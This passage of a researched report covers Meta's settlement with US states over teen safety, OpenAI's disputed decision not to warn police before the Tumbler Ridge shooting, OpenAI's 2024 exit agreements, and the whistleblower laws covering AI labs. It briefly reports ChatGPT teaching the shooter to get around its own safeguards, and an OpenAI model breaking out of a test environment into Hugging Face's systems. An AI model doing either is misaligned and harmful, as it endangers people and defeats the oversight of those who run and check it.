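The reporting requirement looks weaker. Béjar wanted to know whether teenagers got help, but the six-hour deadline covers only how fast Meta answers them. An automatic reply telling a bullied teenager that a comment broke no rules would meet it. Since most of the bullying that users reported in the past broke no rules, Meta could answer on time and help hardly anyone. Béjar had also proposed publishing how often teenagers report problems and what Meta does about them. California's summary doesn't mention any duty to publish those figures, though a foundation might produce better research than the company did.

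The ban on surgery filters has the clearest history inside the company. According to documents in the states' complaint, staff and outside experts argued for a ban in 2019 and 2020, and Zuckerberg refused, saying there was demand for the filters and no data showing harm. Margaret Stewart, a vice president of product design, told him for the record that she thought he was wrong. Six years later the states got a ban for minors. The staff who asked for it deserve credit for the idea, and their emails helped the states show that Meta had known of the concern.

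Hiding like counts may do little for teenagers. Critics of the company had wanted it for years, but Facebook's own test had found that it didn't improve well-being. Béjar also testified that infinite scroll and video autoplay are inherently unsafe for teenagers, but California's list of terms doesn't ban either.

The settlement does not address some of the staff evidence. The time limits apply to Facebook and Instagram, so they do not cover the children in virtual reality whom Savage and Sattizahn had tried to study.

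### Why Meta settled

Meta settled a week after Béjar testified, but the lawyers had been negotiating for more than two years, according to the joint motion, and they could hardly have drafted terms this detailed in a week. His testimony could still have affected the settlement amount or the decision to stop the trial. At that point Mosseri had just started giving evidence, and the states had not yet said whether they would call Zuckerberg.

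The threat of much larger penalties is a better explanation. New Mexico has about 2.1 million people, so the jury's $375 million came to nearly $180 per resident. California, with about 39 million, will get $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion, or between $38 and $54 per resident. If juries elsewhere had matched New Mexico's rate, the states in the main agreement could have won about $50 billion. The comparison is crude because penalties differ from state to state and judges might have reduced them, but Meta's lawyers must have made some version of it. The states also had reasons to compromise, since they could have lost or spent years on appeals while the apps stayed the same. Calvert (2026) makes the general point in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* that neither side in a settlement gets everything it wanted.

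The threat of a large penalty depended on the states being able to prove their case, and they needed internal documents for that. To show deception, they had to compare what executives said in public with what those executives knew. The BEEF survey gave the states the figures, and Béjar's email showed that the most senior people had received similar ones. The email had failed to persuade Zuckerberg, but it was valuable as evidence because Béjar had sent it to him directly, with numbers and a date.

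Béjar could tell a court what the surveys measured and what happened when staff acted on them, and he had dealt with Zuckerberg dozens of times. The states had the power to demand documents and would probably have found the survey eventually without him. But investigators have to know what to ask for, and a company can argue for months about what a slide means.

On cross-examination, Meta's lawyer Brian Stekloff used Béjar's experience against him, asking about the quality of his colleagues and whether he had solved any of the problems he worked on. Béjar said that his colleagues were qualified people whom he respected, and that none of the problems had been solved. His answers support Meta's argument that the problems are hard. That argument is a reasonable response to the charge that Meta failed to fix them, but it does little to answer the charge that Meta misled parents about how common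 they were.

New Mexico's undercover accounts show that a state could build much of a case without help from former employees. The accounts provided good evidence that predators could reach children, but they couldn't show what Zuckerberg had known.

Béjar therefore contributed to the settlement. His evidence was part of the case that made the penalties a realistic threat, and several terms resemble his proposals. Neither the joint motion nor Meta's announcement credits him or any other employee, and Meta says the agreement builds on its own longstanding efforts. Haugen also contributed, because reports based on her documents prompted the investigation in 2021.

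### What could still change

Meta has until late February 2027, six months from the judgment, to make the product changes, so as of December 2026 it is too early to judge whether they work. Their effect will depend heavily on the age checks, because a 15-year-old whom Instagram classifies as an adult has no time limit.

The consent judgment is much less likely to be reversed on appeal than the jury verdicts, because Meta agreed to it. Meta said in March that it would appeal the New Mexico verdict, and higher courts could still reduce or overturn both that award and the one in Los Angeles. The settlement leaves the claims of individuals and school districts in place.

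New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, thinks the other states should have held out for more in their settlement with Meta. He told Gioino (2026), in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, that the agreement doesn't go as far as what his state had already won on its own.

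## OpenAI's debate over warning police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 some employees of OpenAI, the AI lab that makes ChatGPT, wanted the company to call the police about Jesse Van Rootselaar, a user who was then 17. OpenAI closed her account but did not call them. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then six people at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, a small mining town in British Columbia, and then herself.

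The employees were doing ordinary trust-and-safety work. They read what a user had written, decided whether it broke the rules and tried to judge how dangerous the person was.

### From a flag to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published eleven weeks after the shooting, describes how the company handles violent conversations:

1. Software scans what users write and do for signs of rule-breaking. It includes classifiers (programs trained to sort text into categories), reasoning models and blocklists.
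2. Trained staff read the flagged material along with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or escalate the case.
3. If the user has committed an offence that warrants a ban, OpenAI closes the account. It may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop new ones. Users can appeal.
4. In a small number of cases that suggest serious real-world harm, staff investigate further and assess the risk against structured criteria.
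5. If they find an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

Most bans for violence go no further than step 3. Reviewers can ban someone once they find that the person broke a rule, but to refer someone to the police they have to predict what the person will do, usually from text alone.

In August 2025, two months after the decision on Van Rootselaar, OpenAI said publicly that a small team reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to intend harm to others, and that the company might report imminent dangers to the police, according to heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*.

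### What happened in June 2025

Over several days, Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT, and OpenAI's software flagged the account. About a dozen employees then discussed whether to alert the Canadian police. The Wall Street Journal revealed the discussion within two weeks of the shooting. According to The Decoder's summary of the Journal's account, *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, some staff urged a call and management decided against it. Fortune (2026), drawing on the same report, instead states that the group itself decided not to call. The difference matters here because only in the first version did management overrule safety staff.

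The lawsuits that followed make further allegations, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). They allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and public policy under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. The complaints make part of this allegation "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something that plaintiffs think is true but can't yet prove.

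Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the decision. He said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that political and public relations considerations play no part in such decisions. He didn't say in his statement to Bond whether any investigator had recommended a referral. If Kwon is right, OpenAI kept this decision away from its public policy staff, as some Facebook employees had wanted their own company to do. Managers or lawyers could still have overruled the safety staff.

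OpenAI has confirmed the main facts. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, that human reviewers had considered banning the account and referring the case to police. They had not found "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for a referral. After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only when her name became public.

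### The old threshold and the new one

In the same letter, O'Leary told Solomon that OpenAI had since made its criteria "more flexible". Staff now consider that someone may be dangerous even if they haven't mentioned "the target, means, and timing" of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts also help with difficult cases.

| | June 2025 | February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What staff look for | "Credible and imminent planning" | An "imminent and credible risk" |
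| If the user names no target, means or time | Apparently counted heavily against a referral | Staff may still refer |
| Van Rootselaar's first account | Ban only | Ban and referral |

The last row is OpenAI's own judgement. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the account if it discovered it today.

The older approach, like Facebook's published test for a credible threat, depended on specific details. A test like this is easy to apply consistently, but it can miss someone who spends days writing about killing people without choosing a place or date.

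The revised rule still uses the word "imminent", but it is hard to see what the word now means. The attack came eight months after the ban. US prosecutors have charged a man in Washington state with helping Van Rootselaar, and they say the pair's messages about preparing the attack began in November 2025. The June decision not to refer the conversations to police may therefore have been correct under the old rule. If OpenAI would refer the same conversations now, its staff must be reading "imminent" loosely or giving it less weight than the wording suggests.

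### Pressure from Ottawa

Solomon summoned OpenAI after what he called "disturbing reports" about its failure to escalate the warning signs. Its representatives met him and three other ministers on 24 February. According to CFJC Today's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* (2026), the company brought no "substantial new safety measures" but promised to return with concrete proposals. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that the justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened legislation unless OpenAI changed its approach quickly.

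O'Leary's letter came two days after the meeting. Besides describing the revised criteria, she promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, referrals to local helplines for users in distress, and better detection of banned users who return. Solomon welcomed the promises but complained that they lacked "a detailed plan", according to Global News.

Solomon spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 4 March. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that Altman agreed to a direct contact with the RCMP and a review of cases OpenAI had previously flagged. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) describes the request as covering every message flagged in the previous year. Altman also promised a report on how OpenAI would identify high-risk offenders, and Solomon said he would ask the Canadian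 AI Safety Institute, a government body, to examine the company's model (Global News, 2026).

By 10 April the institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). This gives outsiders some chance of checking the new rules. Otherwise, OpenAI can change a referral threshold as easily as Facebook could change a ranking weight, and the public would have trouble noticing. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in the first half of 2026, but these are requests made to OpenAI, not its own referrals to the authorities.

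### The case against reporting more people

Any test for future violence produces false alarms, and even a small error rate produces many of them because real attackers are so rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI flags 10,000 accounts a year for violent talk and that 5 of the users will attack somebody. A strict test that catches 4 of the 5 and wrongly picks out 5 percent of the others would lead OpenAI to report about 500 harmless people. A looser test that catches all 5 but wrongly picks out 20 percent of the others would lead it to report about 2,000 harmless people, roughly 1,500 more than the strict test.

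Some of those people would be novelists or teenagers trying to shock a chatbot, and others would be in real distress. A police visit can frighten someone in a mental health crisis or make the crisis worse, and people who expect one may stop telling anybody about their violent thoughts. OpenAI has less drastic options. In rare cases of acute distress, it can already notify parents who have linked their account to their child's, and in April it said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact.

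Another objection is privacy, because the company has to read private conversations to decide whom to report. A law that punished only the failure to report could make this worse. The Epoch Times opinion article *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, republished by a Canadian civil liberties group, argues that unclear duties and fines of up to 3 percent of global revenue would push companies to be too cautious.

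OpenAI already reports suspected child sexual exploitation on a large scale, and sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for such cases between January and June 2026. But abuse images are illegal in themselves, so reviewers can report them without guessing what the user will do next. Reviewers rarely have such clear evidence when a user talks about violence.

The best reply to the argument about false alarms is that the police may know things that OpenAI doesn't. Officers had been to Van Rootselaar's home several times over her mental health, most recently in spring 2025. They had also seized guns there and later returned them to their lawful owner, about a month before the shooting according to a relative. Conversations that looked ambiguous to a reviewer at OpenAI might have looked much worse to an officer who knew this history, and the police might then have kept the guns out of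 the house.

It is far from certain that a referral would have prevented the attack. The police had already received several warnings. They said in February that they had never seized the main weapon used at the school, although a court filing in November alleged that they had seized it and given it back.

### Lawsuits and a bill

Altman apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. Later that month the families of seven victims sued him and OpenAI, accusing them of failing to warn the authorities and of aiding and abetting the shooting. Students, teachers and others who were at the school filed thirty more complaints on 2 September. British Columbia then brought its own suit, as Moon (2026) reported on 22 September in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. The province also alleges that OpenAI's leaders, including Altman, overruled a recommendation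 from the safety team.

Days later, the federal government said there were "serious questions" for OpenAI after an American journalist published some of the shooter's conversations. According to Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, the conversations showed ChatGPT teaching her how to get around its own safeguards. Better referral rules wouldn't stop ChatGPT from doing that.

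The government had introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), it includes a temporary ban on social media accounts for under-16s, new duties for chatbot services and a regulator with substantial powers to investigate. The text published by the Parliament of Canada would require chatbot operators to adopt "measures to ensure intervention in crisis situations". That phrase alone doesn't specify when a reviewer should call the police. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province had wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

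CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, makes the related criticism that age limits do not settle what a company must do when its systems detect alarming behaviour, which can come from a user of any age. A reporting duty would raise its own constitutional problems, since it would give the police private conversations. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a legal statement tabled on 19 October, does not consider such a duty but still lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable search among the rights that the bill may affect.

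Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024 and now co-directs a nonprofit that studies AI risks, wants the law to require companies to report violent threats. He told Bond that the only people examining these safety systems are "the same people who make money from it". An employee who disagreed with the June 2025 decision had no outside regulator to appeal to, and legal protection for staff who report such decisions is patchy.

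### Advice, disclosure or deaths

OpenAI made several changes, and they don't all have the same cause.

| Change | Timing | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More flexible referral criteria | "Several months" before 26 February 2026, by OpenAI's account | Work with mental health, behavioural and police experts |
| Direct contact with Canadian police | Promised 26 February | The ministers' request |
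| Better detection of returning users | Promised 26 February | Failure to detect the second account |
| Review of past flagged cases | Agreed 4 March | Solomon's request |

The first row is the most surprising. If O'Leary's dates are right, OpenAI probably loosened its criteria before the shooting, so neither it nor the Journal's report could have caused the original revision. The employees who wanted to call the police in June are an obvious possible cause, since the new criteria are closer to their position. But O'Leary credits outside experts and mentions no dispute among staff. OpenAI was also under pressure that August from the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide. The evidence shows only that the revision came after the staff's advice, not that the advice caused it.

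The dates also make OpenAI look worse. OpenAI says an account it had already banned would have met its revised criteria. If those criteria were in force before 10 February, reviewing old cases could have led to a referral before the shooting. Altman agreed to such a review only in March, when a minister asked for it.

The ministers deserve direct credit for the police contact because, according to O'Leary's letter, they asked for it. Their credit for the review rests on Solomon's statement that he asked for it on 4 March and Altman agreed. The disclosure contributed to both. Solomon called the February meeting because of the press reports, and OpenAI arrived two weeks after the shooting with nothing substantial to offer, so the deaths alone had evidently not been enough to produce those commitments. OpenAI had contacted the RCMP after the attack, so the account might well have become public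 eventually, but probably later and with less about the internal debate.

Without the deaths, though, the Journal's story would have been about a company that banned a teenager for violent messages and respected her privacy, and some readers might have thought OpenAI got it right. OpenAI did not follow its staff's advice, but like Béjar's email to Zuckerberg, the advice became useful as evidence. It suggested that people inside the company had recognised the danger at the time, which made it much harder for OpenAI to argue that nobody could have known.

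## OpenAI's exit agreements and legal protection for AI lab staff

An OpenAI employee who quit over the June 2025 decision could have criticised it in public. Two years earlier, OpenAI was telling departing staff that they would lose equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company, so speaking out might have cost the employee a lot of money. In May 2024, former employees and a reporter got OpenAI to drop the demand within a week. Legal protection has come more slowly, and in most of the United States someone who reports a danger at an AI lab still has to point to a law that the lab has broken.

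### What departing staff had to sign

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that employees earn in instalments. Once an instalment has vested, it normally belongs to the employee for good, even if he or she resigns the next day. The exit papers put it at risk again:

1. A termination letter told anyone with vested equity to sign a release of legal claims within 60 days in order to keep it.
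2. The agreement included a non-disparagement clause, which forbade the person to criticise OpenAI for life.
3. It also forbade the person to say that the agreement existed.
4. If someone refused to sign, or signed and then broke the agreement, OpenAI could cancel the equity.

Kelsey Piper revealed the main terms in Vox on 17 May 2024, in a passage that Willison quotes. Employers often ask for a promise like this in return for severance pay, which an employee can turn down and be no worse off, but OpenAI was offering people something they already owned.

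Because the agreement banned people from mentioning it, outsiders had trouble interpreting former employees' silence. William Saunders, who had worked on controlling future AI systems more capable than people, resigned from OpenAI in February 2024. According to *OpenAI Exodus*, a round-up of the departures that spring, he answered "no comment" when someone asked why. He might have signed the agreement or just preferred not to talk.

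Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign its exit agreement. He had joined in 2022 as a governance researcher, according to TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo*, so he was not trust-and-safety staff by title. He left because he no longer believed the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. His refusal put at risk equity worth about $2 million according to TIME, or about $1.7 million according to Gantt's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*. Kokotajlo said the equity was about 85 percent of his family's net worth. If Gantt's figure is right, losing it would have left them with about $300,000.

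In return he could say what he thought of OpenAI, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still applied. He could tell people that he had lost trust in the company's leaders, for example, but not publish an internal safety test to explain why.

### Six days in May

Altman apologised the day after the Vox article. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so if people declined to sign. He also wrote that the provision should never have been in the documents and that he hadn't known about it. Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier.

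On 22 May Vox published leaked company documents. Gizmodo reported that they showed Altman and other senior executives had signed papers giving OpenAI power over former employees' equity. Altman's signature doesn't prove that he read every clause, but Kwon had signed a termination letter that stated the threat plainly, so at least some of the leadership had good reason to know about it.

The next day OpenAI began writing to former employees to say it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the non-disparagement clause unless the clause was mutual. Kokotajlo therefore kept his equity, though he couldn't have known he would when he refused to sign.

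The change can be attributed directly to the disclosure, since Altman was plainly responding to the Vox report. If Kwon's account is right, the company had known about the provision for a month without telling the people it affected, then released them from it within six days of the first article. Kokotajlo contributed by speaking openly about what he had given up, when people who had signed couldn't mention the clause. The former employees who gave Vox the documents may deserve as much credit, but most of them are anonymous.

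The change also cost OpenAI no money, because according to Altman the company had never carried out the threat. Keeping it would have shown every future recruit that their pay wasn't safe. The threat had still worked, because someone deciding whether to sign has to consider what the company could do, and few people would risk most of their savings on its good intentions.

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some of its severance agreements. In July 2024, after a discussion on the forum LessWrong, it said that it had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June. It also said that anyone who had signed such a clause was free to say so, and that it wouldn't enforce the clause against people who raised safety concerns. The removals began nine days after OpenAI's letters started to go out, which suggests that OpenAI's troubles prompted the change.

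### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI labs published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

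Its argument was that AI labs know far more about the risks of their systems than they have to tell anyone. Staff could fill the gap, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from going public, and whistleblower laws mostly protected reports of illegal conduct, whereas many of the risks weren't yet regulated. The signatories asked the labs for four commitments:

1. Don't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and don't punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
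2. Provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. Support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
4. Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The labs had already begun to do what the letter asked about non-disparagement. OpenAI's release came 12 days before the letter and Anthropic's review started three days before, so the letter can't have caused either, though several signatories had been part of the earlier dispute.

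Anonymous reporting has made the most progress in law. Since January 2026, California has required the largest labs to run an anonymous internal channel, update the person who made a report every month, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. OpenAI had published its own policy on raising concerns in October 2024. No American law requires labs to offer staff a route to an independent expert body. As a partial substitute, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) lets staff put anonymous questions to a panel of experts without revealing confidential information, according to Koivula and Koch's guide to European whistleblower law.

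Outsiders can't easily check whether a lab has a culture of open criticism. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague and that the decision had nothing to do with her objections. She denies any discrimination. Either account could be true, but colleagues who believe hers will hesitate to object to the next launch.

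The request about publishing confidential information has made the least progress. It was the hardest for a company to accept, because agreeing meant letting employees decide when the company's own procedures had failed. European law protects some people who publish such information, but neither California's law nor the main proposal in Congress does.

### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up the financial rewards US law offers whistleblowers. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, meaning reports that employers cannot legally punish them for making, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement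 terms.

An SEC rule bars companies from impeding people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency. A complaint under this rule only has to show what the agreements said, whereas Haugen's lawyers had to argue that research on teenagers mattered to investors. No penalty against OpenAI has become public.

The exit agreements had a clearer effect in Congress. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who had worked on whistleblower law for decades, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. A statement from his Senate Judiciary Committee, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, gives AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements as a reason for the bill, which is good evidence that the 2024 disclosures helped bring it about.

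### How the laws compare

| Law and status | Who is covered | Lawful dangers that count | Who may receive a report | Main remedies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 1047: vetoed September 2024 | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | An unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties | State officials; the company | Court orders against retaliation |
| California's SB 53: in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | A "catastrophic risk" | State attorney general, federal authorities, certain managers and colleagues | Damages, legal costs, early court orders |
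| New York's RAISE Act: in force from January 2027 | Nobody | None | Nobody | None |
| New York Labor Law, section 740: in force in its present form since January 2022 | Current and former employees and contractors, in any industry | A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies | Reinstatement, back pay, sometimes punitive damages |
| EU Whistleblower Directive: covers the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Almost anyone who learns of a breach through work | None, though a reasonable belief that there was a breach is enough | The company, authorities and, in some cases, the public | Reinstatement and back pay |
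| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act: not law as of August 2026 | Current and former employees and contractors | A failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, certain managers and colleagues | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

Hardly any public evidence shows how people have used the new AI provisions. California's attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to begin publishing annual summaries of whistleblower reports, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The EU's reporting channel is confidential.

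### California narrows its protection

More than 100 current and former employees of AI labs publicly supported SB 1047, a broad safety bill that included whistleblower protection. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. He did not single out the whistleblower section in his veto message.

Newsom signed its successor, SB 53, a year later. Like the Right to Warn letter, it treats some dangers as worth reporting even if they break no law. But Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that negotiations had narrowed the protection, and an analysis by the California State Assembly lists the removal of contractors among the late amendments. Labs often hire contractors to attack their models to find weaknesses, so the amendment excluded some of the people most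 likely to find a danger.

Any employee can report a breach of SB 53, such as a lab ignoring its published safety framework or misleading the public about catastrophic risks. Only a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, can report a danger that breaks no law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the phrase could include everyone who works on information security or only a small part of the safety team. The institute sees an advantage in the limit because reports will come from people who understand the risks. But an engineer on another team who finds a serious problem will have to guess whether a court would consider them covered.

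The danger must also be a catastrophic risk, meaning that a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. The violence that OpenAI's reviewers feared in June 2025 would not have qualified, because none of these describes a user planning a shooting.

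SB 53 gives staff stronger protection after a lab retaliates. Under the text published by FindLaw, an employee first has to show that reporting contributed to the retaliation, such as a dismissal. The lab then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway. A judge can block the dismissal while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would deter other staff from speaking up. The state's own penalty, however, is small, at up to $10,000 per violation. That is 0.002 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for the law's strictest duties.

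Protection from retaliation also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on the report. The institute notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the lab hasn't broken a law. The lab could still go ahead with the release even if the researcher followed the procedure and kept her job.

### New York's older law does more

Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* describes protections in an early version of the bill. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 according to Davis Polk, has none. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* lists their absence among the main differences between New York's law and California's.

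Staff in New York may nevertheless have better protection than those in California, because of section 740, a general employment law. According to a New York State court decision, until 2022 it protected employees only if their employer had broken a law and the breach created a substantial and specific danger to the public. Now a reasonable belief in either a breach or such a danger is enough. The law also covers former employees and independent contractors, according to Best Lawyers. It doesn't require 50 casualties, and the Institute for Law & AI reads it as covering serious harm to even one person. Employees must normally make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before they go to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger.

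### The European route

The EU directive protects the widest range of people, including suppliers, job applicants, volunteers, and colleagues or relatives who might suffer for someone else's report. An employer that punishes a whistleblower has to prove that the report wasn't the reason. People can report to the company first or go straight to a public authority. They can go public if neither deals with the problem properly in the time allowed, usually three months, or at once if they reasonably believe the danger is imminent. They may reveal trade secrets only if this is necessary to expose a breach and serves the public interest.

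The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable general AI models, has a secure inbox for reports. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* says people can write anonymously in any EU language and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. They should hear back within three months, or six in exceptional cases, about what the office has done, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. When the tool launched, confidentiality was the main safeguard for people reporting breaches of the AI Act. Protection from retaliation followed on 2 August 2026, when the office also began enforcing the Act.

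A researcher in San Francisco can use the inbox, but AIWI says the protection from retaliation covers only people whose contracts fall under EU law. Most staff at the leading American labs would therefore have to rely on anonymity. Koivula and Koch add that it is unclear whether the directive covers risks from models that labs use only internally, and that some countries have put the directive into national law badly.

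### The federal bill

US law protects whistleblowers industry by industry. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that a federal statute covers railway workers, but no general federal law protects private employees. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and her co-authors argue that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had warned the government beforehand.

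The U.S. Senate bill *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect AI lab employees who report a danger to public safety, public health or national security, or a security lapse that might let someone steal an advanced AI system. An employee who faced retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, then go to federal court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. No contract could take these rights away or force the dispute into private arbitration.

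However, the bill protects a report about a lawful danger only if the employee reasonably believes there has been a "failure to appropriately respond" to that danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, point out that no other federal whistleblower law has this phrase and that the bill doesn't define it. A lab could add a weak filter, call that an appropriate response and argue that the employee had nothing to report. Giving an employer the chance to fix a problem is reasonable, but a court would have to decide whether the fix was good enough, which is probably what the employee and the lab already disagreed about.

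The bill also doesn't clearly cover equity. Suppose a lab fires a researcher who earns $300,000 a year and she wins her case a year later. Double back pay would give her $600,000 plus interest. If the dismissal also cost her $1.7 million in unvested equity, it would be unclear how that loss would be handled, because courts haven't settled the question. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to name equity explicitly and, like the SEC's rule, ban agreements that discourage reporting, because an unenforceable clause can still frighten someone who doesn't know it is unenforceable. The bill also leaves a gap in protection for outside testers, since many work for organisations that the lab doesn't pay.

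The bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, had proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gave it a better chance of a vote. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a House draft from Rep. Obernolte's office the same month, has its own section on retaliation. But it would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Congress is also considering the FRONTIER Act, after a year of further resignations from AI labs.

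### A legal but dangerous release

Suppose a researcher learns that next week her lab will release a chatbot that draws vulnerable people into delusions in tests. She has told her managers, but they have decided to go ahead, and she knows of no law against the release. Gantt uses a similar case to show the limits of SB 53. The table compares the researcher's position with that of someone who thinks a new model could help a user make a biological weapon that kills thousands. It assumes that both report to a government body that the relevant law recognises.

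| Where the person works | Chatbot that worsens delusions | Model that helps to make a weapon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, on the team for catastrophic risks | Not protected | Protected |
| California, on an unrelated team | Not protected | Probably not protected |
| California, as a contractor | Not protected | Not protected |
| New York, as an employee or contractor | Protected | Protected |
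| Under an EU contract | Protected if she reasonably suspects a breach of EU law | The same |
| Anywhere in the US, if the federal bill passes | Protected if she reasonably believes that the lab failed to respond appropriately | The same |

An employee in California could improve her chances of legal protection by looking for a breach. If the lab had published a safety framework promising a particular test for catastrophic risks and then skipped the test, she could report that, whatever team she worked on. This would help more with the weapon than with the chatbot, because the frameworks SB 53 requires deal with catastrophic risks. A breach would be easier to find in Europe, where the AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks to the public. A release that looks legal under American law might therefore break European law.

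As Gantt notes, she might also have a claim under court-made rules against firing people for reasons that violate public policy, but she would find out whether she did only after losing her job. With a week to go, that uncertainty could keep her quiet.

If she took the test results to a reporter, none of the American laws in the table would clearly protect her. The people who gave Vox OpenAI's exit papers in 2024 took the same risk. Under an EU contract, she could go public immediately with legal protection if she reasonably believed that the release broke EU law and put people in imminent danger.

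## Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the response in Congress

When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026, he posted a warning on X, under his own name, that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He disclosed no test results or internal documents. Within days, dozens of members of Congress called for action. By early December, Congress had several serious bills, but none had become law. It had been working on two of the main proposals since before Coxon's post.

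### What he gave up and what he claimed

Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from large amounts of text, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). He was not safety staff. He had spent three years researching how to train models, mostly at OpenAI, and four months at Anthropic. Anthropic staff must stay six months before any equity vests, he said in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), so he left two months too early to own any. He still held equity in OpenAI.

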